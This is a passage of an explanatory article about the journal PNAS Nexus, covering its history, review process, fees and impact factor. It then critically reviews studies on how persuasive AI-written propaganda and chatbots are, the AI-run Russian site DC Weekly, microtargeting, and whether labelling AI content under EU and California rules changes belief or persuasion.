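# PNAS Nexus and its studies on AI risk, persuasion and policy

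## What is PNAS Nexus, and where does it stand among journals that publish research on AI?

PNAS Nexus is a peer-reviewed scientific journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, a private society of elected scientists that advises the American government. The academy produces it with Oxford University Press, and anyone can read it for free. It covers the biological, physical and social sciences, mathematics, engineering and medicine. Since its first issue in March 2022, it has published experiments and surveys on how persuasive AI-written text is, whether labeling such text helps, and what the public thinks of AI's risks. The academy also publishes a separate and far better-known journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which dates from 1914.

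### How the journal began

The National Academy of Sciences (2021) announced the journal on 20 May 2021 and named Karen Nelson, a specialist in microbial genomics, as its first editor-in-chief. Submissions opened that August. The first issue came out on 2 March 2022, and the National Academy of Sciences (2022) highlighted work for the press on subjects as varied as vaccination strategies, the posture of Neanderthals and the effect of daylight saving time on cycling. Yannis Yortsos, a chemical engineer at the University of Southern California, has edited the journal since December 2022.

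In *Welcome, PNAS Nexus!* (McNutt, 2022), Marcia McNutt, then the academy's president, made the case for another journal. She granted that the internet is "awash with research publications" and that some of them exist only to take money from authors. But she argued that research combining engineering, computing and the physical and life sciences had few good outlets, and that PNAS concentrates on basic science. She also noted that some funders require open access and forbid their grantees to publish in "hybrid" journals, which sell subscriptions but let authors pay to make individual articles free to read. PNAS is a hybrid journal, so these researchers needed another outlet.

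McNutt's last argument relied on a precedent. While she edited *Science*, its publisher launched an open-access sister journal, *Science Advances*, whose first impact factor (a measure of average citations, explained below) was the highest of any open-access journal at launch. The competition did not hurt *Science*. The precedent has held only in part for PNAS Nexus, whose impact factor is about a third of that of *Science Advances*. The argument from funders' rules has held up better because it never depended on how well the journal did.

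### How a paper gets in

A manuscript goes first to the editorial office, which can reject it without review. If it passes, a member of the editorial board decides whether to send it out, usually to two independent reviewers. Review is single anonymous, according to the journal's membership entry with OASPA, an association of open-access publishers, so reviewers know who the authors are but stay anonymous to them. The board member weighs the reports, checks any revision against them and makes the decision. If the paper is accepted, its title page names that board member.

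PNAS allows only members of the National Academy of Sciences on its editorial board. The board of PNAS Nexus also includes members of the sister academies of engineering and medicine and some outside experts, according to the academy's brochure *Discovering PNAS and PNAS Nexus*. The newer journal accepts papers in fields that PNAS may consider too specialized.

When PNAS declines a manuscript, its editors can suggest transferring it to PNAS Nexus. If the authors agree, PNAS Nexus receives the files along with the decision letter and any reviewers' reports, and the authors can add a revised version with a reply to each criticism. Acceptance is not automatic, because the PNAS Nexus board works independently of PNAS and applies its own criteria, according to the journal's *Submitting to the PNAS portfolio*. A paper in PNAS Nexus may therefore have been declined by PNAS first, or its authors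 may have chosen PNAS Nexus from the start.

The journal is gold open access, which means that every article is free to read immediately and authors usually pay a fee to cover the cost. Manusights' *PNAS Nexus APC and Open Access* (2026), a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, gives the fee as $3,599, or $2,101 for a short "brief report", as listed in the publisher's calculator in October 2026. Authors in low- and middle-income countries can get a waiver or discount, and others can ask for one.

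McNutt's sceptic has a point here. A journal that charges for each accepted paper earns more by accepting more, so it matters how selective the journal is. At 400 to 500 articles a year, the list price would bring in roughly $1.4 million to $1.8 million before waivers and discounts. PNAS Nexus does not publish an acceptance rate. In a July editorial, *On phase transitions to interdisciplinary and convergent research*, Yortsos (2026) counted nearly 6,000 submissions since August 2021 and more than 1,800 published articles, which suggests a rate of about 30%.

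The true acceptance rate could be quite different from this estimate. Both counts are round numbers. Some of the 6,000 manuscripts were presumably still under review, which lowers the estimate, while the 1,800 articles may include editorials and other pieces that didn't go through competitive selection, which raises it. Transferred papers add further uncertainty because they have already been through another journal's process. Still, PNAS accepted 13% of direct submissions in 2025, according to Manusights' *PNAS Impact Factor*, and only large counting errors could explain the gap between the two journals. PNAS Nexus is very probably easier to get into, though it rejects most of what it receives.

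### AI in the journal

In the same editorial, Yortsos named five themes in the journal's recent articles. One, "Human–Technology Interactions", includes AI and large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text that write text in reply to instructions) and their social consequences. He disclosed that ChatGPT had helped him draw up the list and said the list matched the editors' experience. He gave no article counts, so the list is better evidence of what he wants the journal to be than of how many AI papers it publishes.

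What he wants is fairly clear. Yortsos (2023), in *Happy first birthday, PNAS Nexus*, had already used AI as his example of a discovery that affects many disciplines almost at once, with social effects that are hard to predict. By 2026 he was comparing AI to a phase transition, by way of the growth law dA/dt = kA^m, where A measures innovation. With m = 1 growth is exponential; with m above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. (He conceded that a rigorous reader might find the exercise contrived.)

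Studying how people and machines affect each other differs from technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to check whether they do. Alignment research is hard to find in PNAS Nexus, though the journal's 1,800 articles span every branch of science and may well include some. A reader who wants to know how to detect deception in a model would do better to start elsewhere.

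### The neighbouring venues

Most technical AI safety work appears at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, on preprint servers such as arXiv, and on the websites of AI companies and research groups. The conferences review papers against fixed deadlines and take roughly four months to decide. Preprints go online within days, without peer review. Journals play a minor role in this field and matter most for research on people, which psychologists and political scientists still expect to see in journals.

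The table compares PNAS Nexus with other journals that publish research on AI. The impact factors are for 2025, and Clarivate (2026), the company that calculates them, released them on 17 June.

| Venue | Impact factor | Access | Typical AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNAS Nexus | 4.8 | Free at once | Experiments and surveys on persuasion, labels and attitudes |
| PNAS | 9.5 | Free after six months, or at once for a fee | Behavioural experiments, including one on existential-risk narratives |
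| *Science Advances* | 13.9 | Free at once | AI applied in many sciences; some behavioural work |
| *Science* | 47.3 | Free after a delay | Major results, including a 2025 persuasion experiment |
| *Nature* | 56.1 | Subscription, or free at once for a fee | Major results, including a 2025 persuasion experiment |
| Machine-learning conferences | None | Free | Technical work, including much of AI safety |
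| Preprint servers | None | Free | Everything, before review |

The journals' fees also differ. The regular fee for immediate open access in PNAS is $6,075 in 2026, according to SUB Göttingen's *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2025), a German university library's guide for its researchers. If authors don't pay for immediate open access, their PNAS article requires a subscription for the first six months, according to the University of California's *National Academy of Sciences open access agreement*.

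Speed is harder to compare, and the published figures don't support a ranking because they cover different parts of the process. According to figures collected by Manusights, PNAS took 45 days to reach a first decision after review in 2025 and 6.5 months from submission to online publication. LetPub, an editing company whose *PNAS Nexus* page relies partly on reports from authors, gives an average of 17 weeks for peer review at that journal. Journal Metrics calculated a median of 376 days from submission to acceptance at *Nature*, based on a sample of 100 papers. Researchers also spend months designing a study and collecting answers, so the AI model they tested will often be out of date by the time the article is published, and it is worth checking which model a paper used.

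PNAS Nexus has an impact factor of 4.8, up from 3.8 a year earlier, which means that its articles from 2023 and 2024 received an average of 4.8 citations each during 2025. Readers can infer very little about any one article from this average. For example, ten papers would average 4.8 citations if nine had one each and the tenth had 39. Citation habits also differ between fields, which makes a single ranking of general journals misleading. LetPub ranks PNAS Nexus 23rd of 140 multidisciplinary science journals by impact factor, but 9th of 275 in interdisciplinary social science. The social science ranking is more relevant to a study of how voters respond to AI-written text. Readers also can't tell from citations whether a result is right, so they have to look at the study's design.

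Because the names are similar, a news story that credits a finding to "PNAS" or "the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences" may be about a paper in PNAS Nexus, which has a different board and different criteria. Readers can tell from the paper's DOI, the permanent identifier printed with every article, which contains the word "pnasnexus" if the paper is from PNAS Nexus.

### How to read a survey experiment

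Much of the journal's research on AI and public opinion uses survey experiments, which can test, for example, whether reading an AI-written article changes people's views. Researchers recruit respondents, usually online, and a computer randomly assigns what each of them sees before answering. Some read the article, while a control group reads nothing or something unrelated. If the groups are large, random assignment makes them similar on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance can explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the article. An ordinary survey cannot support that conclusion, because people who read AI-written articles may have held different views from other people before reading them.

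What the experiment measures depends on what the control group reads. If its members read nothing, the experiment measures whether the AI's article persuades at all. If they read an article by a human writer, it measures whether the AI persuades better than the human. An AI that is only as persuasive as a skilled propagandist might show a large effect in the first design but would show none in the second.

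In an invented example, 36% of 1,000 people who read an article agree with its claim, compared with 30% of 1,000 people in the control group. The effect is 6 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. Because 36 is a fifth more than 30, a headline could also correctly call this a 20% increase, which sounds much bigger.

A fresh sample of respondents would have given a slightly different answer, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval with the estimate. They calculate this range by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of cases if they repeated the study many times. For two percentages p₁ and p₂ (written as fractions) from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual approximation is:

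$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

In the example, the interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. With only 250 people in each group, it would run from about −2 to 14. That range includes zero, so the smaller study could neither rule out nor establish that the article had no effect. Reports of "no effect" often confuse failing to rule this out with establishing it.

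In many studies, participants give a rating instead of a yes or no, and the scales differ between studies. To compare results, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings spread. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, the average reader of the article would score higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the article had no effect.

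Researchers who measure many outcomes in many subgroups will find some differences by chance, and they may be tempted to report only those. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. PNAS Nexus also accepts registered reports, a stricter format in which reviewers judge the plan before the data are collected.

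The setting is still artificial. Respondents are usually paid to read a text they might otherwise have scrolled past, and they typically give their opinion minutes later. That opinion may drift back within a week, and a changed answer on a questionnaire does not necessarily mean a changed vote. Online panels can also differ from the wider population in ways that weighting by age, sex and education does not fix.

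## Can AI write propaganda that persuades, and has it been used?

AI could write persuasive propaganda by the end of 2021, and at least one Russian-backed website was using it by September 2023. PNAS Nexus published the main evidence on both points. It is much less clear how many people such propaganda persuades outside a survey.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real propaganda with articles by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The real propaganda consisted of six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, and the researchers discarded drafts only if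 they were too short or too long.

The researchers also summarized each original article in a one-sentence thesis. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and another was that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each rated four of the theses without reading anything about them, which provided the control data. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those theses.

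| What respondents read | Agreed with the thesis | Gain over control (points) | Share of the real propaganda's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% | – | – |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, off-message articles removed | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt and best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

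GPT-3 achieved about five sixths of the real propaganda's effect with almost no human help. Two of its 18 articles never made the intended claim, and removing them eliminated most of the difference. The researchers got about the same improvement by editing the prompt, replacing the excerpt with their own clear thesis and correcting the poor English in the example articles. With either approach, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

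The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best of the three articles on each topic. Picking the highest of three noisy scores raises the average even if the articles are equally persuasive. The real propaganda got no such boost because it had only one version per topic. A propagandist would have to test articles on readers first to do the same.

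The design may also have favoured GPT-3. The researchers measured agreement with the point they had asked GPT-3 to make, which might not have been the original article's point if they had misread it. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also asked readers whether the articles were trustworthy and well written. GPT-3 did at least as well as the propagandists on these questions, though only 38.7% of readers found the real propaganda trustworthy.

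The same authors presented the result to policymakers in *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), a brief from Stanford HAI, the university institute that had partly funded the work. It urged governments and social media platforms to recognize that language models make persuasive propaganda much cheaper to produce. That's plausible, but the experiment measured persuasion, not cost, so evidence on production had to come from a real campaign.

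### A Russian-backed site switches to AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but its journalists were fictional. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site had helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the story on social media.

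Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, had downloaded nearly all of the site's articles before the exposure, and they could date its switch to AI almost to the day. They could trace every story published before 20 September 2023 to another website, usually The Gateway Pundit or the Russian state outlet RT, from which DC Weekly had copied it nearly word for word. For stories published from that date on, searches for the same wording elsewhere found nothing. Yet many of these stories had the same facts, quotations and images as articles that Fox News or Russian state media had published that day. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles contained stray notes revealing the operators' instructions, for example to favour Republicans over Democrats. The operators also had AI score possible source articles for importance.

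After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues cautiously used the busier period before that as their baseline.

They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure of this is questionable. They used a statistical model that estimates what share $p_i$ of an article belongs to each of 28 topics, and calculated each article's entropy:

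$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero if an article has a single topic and rises as the article mixes more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles became more mixed, but this doesn't show that the site's coverage broadened. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of broader coverage, since Fox News and the Russian state outlets covered more subjects than the few partisan sites DC Weekly had copied before. A separate classifier also detected more content about guns and crime in October than in June, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

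To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch to AI and ten after. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their theses. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. A survey of this size could have missed a small loss in persuasiveness. Still, the older articles set a high standard for the AI rewrites, because most were copies of professionally written partisan journalism.

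A before-and-after comparison of one site can show that output rose when the operators adopted AI, but not that AI caused the whole increase. The operators may have hired people or received more money at the same time, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also had no similar site that kept copying by hand to use as a comparison. The Hamas attack on Israel, less than three weeks after the switch to AI, also changed what news sites were writing about.

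The DC Weekly study also does not show that AI made the operation's lies more successful. The yacht story was one of over a dozen fictions that the operators had carefully crafted. The rewritten news articles probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) tell policymakers that AI can expand propaganda output without a loss of credibility. The DC Weekly study supports that claim for one site and one subject.

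### A forecast of daily attacks

In *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields*, published in PNAS Nexus, Johnson, Sear and Illari (2024) predicted that malicious groups would be carrying out AI attacks almost daily by mid-2024. They had mapped extremist communities on many social media platforms and the mainstream communities these linked to, and estimated that this network contained over a billion people.

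They had no data on AI attacks, so they borrowed a pattern from cyberattacks and from algorithmic attacks on financial markets, where the gaps between successive attacks shrink:

$$\tau_n = \tau_1 n^{-\beta}$$

Here τₙ is the nth gap, τ₁ is the first and β is the speed at which attackers improve. Johnson and colleagues put τ₁ at about 100 days. If β is 2, the tenth gap is one day and the first ten add up to about five months. (The paper gives log β, not β, as about 2. But that would make β about 100 and shrink the gap to practically nothing after one attack, so it is probably a slip.)

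They called these estimates "obviously crude", and the predicted date seems to depend as much on the starting date as on the formula. The August 2023 preprint, Johnson, Sear and Illari's *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (2023), used the same two values but predicted daily attacks by early 2024. In both versions, the predicted date is roughly five months after the version appeared.

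Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack, which the paper doesn't define. If a steady stream of AI-written propaganda from one group counts, the attacks began earlier than forecast. DC Weekly made its switch on 20 September 2023, the day after PNAS Nexus received the manuscript. In July 2024 American authorities exposed a Russian network of nearly 1,000 fake accounts run with a custom AI tool, according to the review *AI-driven disinformation*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. That count includes scams and cybercrime, and it leaves out groups that OpenAI didn't catch or that used other companies' models. AI propaganda became routine for some groups, but nobody has the count of daily attacks needed to test the formula.

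The prediction about tools was less accurate. Johnson and colleagues expected malicious groups to prefer basic models such as GPT-2, which runs on a laptop and has no filter against inflammatory requests. But DC Weekly used a more advanced OpenAI model, and its filters evidently didn't stop the operators. OpenAI also found that the groups it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working.

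### Does it help to tailor the message?

AI could also make microtargeting cheap, by rewriting a political message to suit each reader's traits. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested this in four studies, each with between 440 and about 800 British participants. They focused on one personality trait, openness to experience, and used a language model to predict how far each advert would appeal to people with a lot of it. Participants rated how persuasive ten adverts were and filled in a personality questionnaire. The mismatch between person i and advert j was:

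$$\text{mismatch}_{ij} = |z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j)|$$

where z is the distance from the average in standard deviations. With real Facebook adverts, people gave lower ratings the greater the mismatch, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.08 in two studies. The researchers then had AI rewrite adverts for people high or low in openness. The coefficient was only −0.01 for GPT-3, just short of statistical significance, and −0.03 for ChatGPT.

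Simchon and colleagues agree that these effects are small but argue that they add up. In their simulation, well-matched adverts would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They count people as persuaded if their rating of the advert passes the middle of the scale, but people can find an advert persuasive without changing their minds. They cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people find a message and how much it changes their opinions, so the ratings are only a rough guide to changed opinions. The ChatGPT study was the only one with a significant result for AI-written adverts, and the only one they hadn't preregistered.

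Researchers who measured opinions directly have found little or no benefit from tailoring messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 information about each participant, and its tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two American experiments with about 1,800 people each, on immigration and on schools. GPT-4 shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points on average, and tailoring had no detectable additional effect.

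Researchers who think tailoring works can reasonably reply that matching a message's style to someone's personality is different from giving a model their age, party and religion. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, again found that personality-matched adverts did better, even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with their critics that their GPT-4 study doesn't rule out effective AI tailoring.

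The best estimate so far comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger set of experiments published in *Science*. It tested three ways of tailoring and found an average gain of 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they would have missed an effect this small. Tailoring probably helps, but very little, at least with the personal data and methods researchers have tried.

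### What larger studies found

Goldstein and colleagues had suggested that their result was a lower bound, partly because better models were coming. For single messages, bigger models have brought modest gains. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed 25,982 Americans messages written by researchers or by one of 24 models. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by about 5.8 points. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers, and a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) roughly matched the leading models of early 2024. The larger models' advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Much of GPT-3's shortfall in the propaganda experiment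 likewise came from two articles that missed the point.

The 5.8 points are an average movement along a scale, while GPT-3's 19 is the share of people who crossed into agreement, so the sizes of the two figures can't be compared directly. The propaganda experiment also used claims that many respondents had probably never considered, and people tend to hold firmer views on immigration or health care.

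*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-3 experiment. The overall difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so one may still be more persuasive than the other in some settings.

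Conversation is one setting where AI is more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues had found no benefit from conversation, but their effects were smaller, so the same proportional gain would have been only one or two points, around the limit of what they could detect.

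The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. But it also reduced accuracy. With this instruction, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, down from 78% with other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because explicitly telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Training also helped. The researchers built a second model to predict which reply would persuade best, and with its help a small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Johnson and colleagues may therefore have been right that small models would be good enough for malicious groups, although DC Weekly didn't use one.

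*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before real elections and found larger effects than video adverts typically have. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot in 2024 moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Few Americans changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points.

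Newer models have been even more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, while a campaign-style video with a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Telling the models to provide facts helped some but made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, so the *Science* finding doesn't hold for every model. The chatbots may have outperformed the video partly because they held conversations of about seven turns, while the video lasted a minute at most. A human campaigner chatting for as long might have done equally well.

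### Would it work outside a survey?

The main objection to nearly all of this research is that, outside a survey, most people would scroll past the article. If only one in 50 people who saw a GPT-3 article read it, a 19-point effect on readers would average about 0.4 points across everyone who saw it.

This is less of a problem for comparisons between AI and human writers. Respondents read the GPT-3 articles and the real propaganda under the same conditions, so the finding that GPT-3 was about five sixths as effective could hold even if both effects are much smaller in real life. That finding wouldn't hold if people were less likely to click on the AI's articles, which the experiment didn't test. Goldstein and colleagues also point out that a real campaign can show people many articles, while their respondents read only one on each topic. Repetition might make up for some of the lost attention,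 but none of these studies measured how much.

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* experiments could stop after two turns without losing their fee, yet they continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests interest, but only among people who had already signed up for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues regard attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, because the long, fact-filled conversations that work best may be the hardest to get people to have. Argyle and colleagues also expect that distraction could shrink their effects. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. A covert campaign would hide this, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

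*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) discusses evidence that some paid participants in online surveys now have AI agents answer for them. This is unlikely to have affected Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, because they collected their answers almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who repeats the experiment today will first have to check that people are doing the reading.

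## Does it matter whether people know that AI made the content?

Since August 2026, European law has required visible labels on some AI-generated content. The European Commission said in a press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), that these rules would help people recognize AI content and so reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". PNAS Nexus has published four papers on how people respond when told that AI made the content. Labels lowered belief in misleading images and in news headlines. But when an AI argued for a policy or against a conspiracy theory, telling people that it was an AI made no detectable difference.

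### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide AI systems and people who use them professionally. Providers must add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, so that software can detect this content. Professional users must visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics or health. They don't have to label text if someone has properly reviewed its substance and a person or company takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A spelling check doesn't count as review, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Private individuals who post deepfakes for personal use don't have to label them.

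These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, so the whole article is now in force. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. At first, it required AI services with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden information about the origin of images, video and audio, and to offer users an optional visible label, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). An amendment on 30 September, effective immediately, dropped the visible label requirement but extended the hidden disclosure to smaller services, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law doesn't cover text. As of December 2026, California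 doesn't require AI companies to offer a visible label, so experiments on such labels bear mainly on the European rules.

### Labels on arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how labels affect political persuasion, reported in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies: geoengineering, importing drugs, paying college athletes, or the legal liability of social media platforms. They chose little-discussed topics so that people would be persuadable, and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. A third of the participants were told that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", a third that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

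Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and the messages moved it by 9.74 points on average. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed an AI wrote the message, and 89.3% of those who saw the human label believed a person did. Yet the labels had no significant effect on support, on how accurate people found the message, or on whether they would share it.

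| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label vs no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label vs human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label vs human label, only people who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

The first comparison matters most for policy, because human-written content normally carries no label. Its interval is compatible with an AI label that reduces persuasion by up to 1.7 points, which is a little under a fifth of the messages' effect. It isn't compatible with a label that halves the effect. Gallegos and colleagues had planned for about 1,500 people, enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the difference:

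$$n \propto \frac{1}{\delta^2}$$

The researchers would have needed nine times as many people, or about 13,500, to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference. They acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect, and that even a small effect could matter across a whole electorate.

The last row comes close to showing that people trust a human expert more. But the researchers got this result after dropping 57 people who didn't believe the human label and only 29 who didn't believe the AI label, so the remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented.

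The researchers also looked for differences by party, education, age, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI, and found one only for age. Among older participants, the AI label was 3.13 points less persuasive than the human label (interval 0.46 to 5.80), and this remained significant after a correction for testing several groups. However, the paper's abstract lists age among the traits across which the results held. The age difference is one result out of several, and it doesn't show that an AI label is less persuasive than no label among older people.

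The word "expert" is a bigger problem, because a label under the EU's rules won't call the AI an expert. People might discount a message because AI wrote it but give it extra credit for expertise, and these two effects could have cancelled out in the comparison with no label. In the comparison with the human label, both labels included the word, and the estimate leans slightly against AI. I would not read much into such a small difference, but a plain "AI-generated" label could still have an effect that this study missed.

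Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversations. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that experts reject, and then had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which argued against it with facts. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

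The researchers never said that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of people in the expert group clearly wrote as if they had talked to a person and 21% suspected an AI; the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, compared with 42.7%), but the result held even assuming the dropouts hadn't changed their minds at all.

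Other researchers disagree about whether the messenger matters. Boissin and colleagues themselves cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections of false claims worked better under a human expert's name. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed even though people perceive them as AI, which suggests that the perception is a handicap. Chatbots can evidently change people's minds when people know they are AI, but they might do slightly better if people didn't know.

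### Labels on images and headlines

Labels had clearer effects on fake images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. One post implied that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while they arrested him in New York, and another implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism.

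Participants first said how likely they were to share the post. They then did unrelated tasks before rating whether the claim was true, so the labels' effect on belief lasted at least briefly. Averaged over all the wordings, labels lowered belief by 0.21 SD in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second, and intended sharing by 0.15 and 0.11 SD respectively.

The first experiment used four labels modeled on those of social media platforms. In the second, the researchers built labels from two parts to separate information about how the image was made from a warning that it could mislead.

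| Experiment | What the label conveyed | Effect on belief (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| 1 | "Artificial": edited or digitally altered | about −0.20 |
| 1 | "Manipulated": altered, manipulated or fabricated | −0.27 |
| 1 | "False": reviewed by fact-checkers | −0.23 |
| 2 | Generated using AI | about −0.23 |
| 2 | Edited or digitally altered | about −0.17 |
| 2 | Could mislead people | about −0.21 |
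| 2 | Generated using AI and could mislead people | −0.34 |
| 2 | Edited or digitally altered and could mislead people | −0.28 |

The approximate figures are based on the averages that Wittenberg and colleagues published, assuming the groups were the same size. The label "Manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-generated" did, but the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the combined labels had the largest effects, though these were smaller than the effects of the separate labels added together.

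Sharing depended more on the wording. The plain AI label changed intended sharing by −0.04 and −0.07 SD, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The other three labels all reduced it in the first experiment. People share posts for reasons other than accuracy, such as amusement, and learning that an image is AI-generated may not make it less amusing. The results reflect stated intentions about a single post, and some participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first. More people would presumably miss it in a busy feed.

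Every image in these experiments was misleading, so lower belief was always an improvement. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, also tested labels on true content. In their first study, about 2,000 Americans rated 16 headlines, half of them true, on a scale from 1 to 6. For each story, some people saw the original headline and others saw a version by ChatGPT. The researchers labeled some headlines as AI-generated, including human-written ones in one group.

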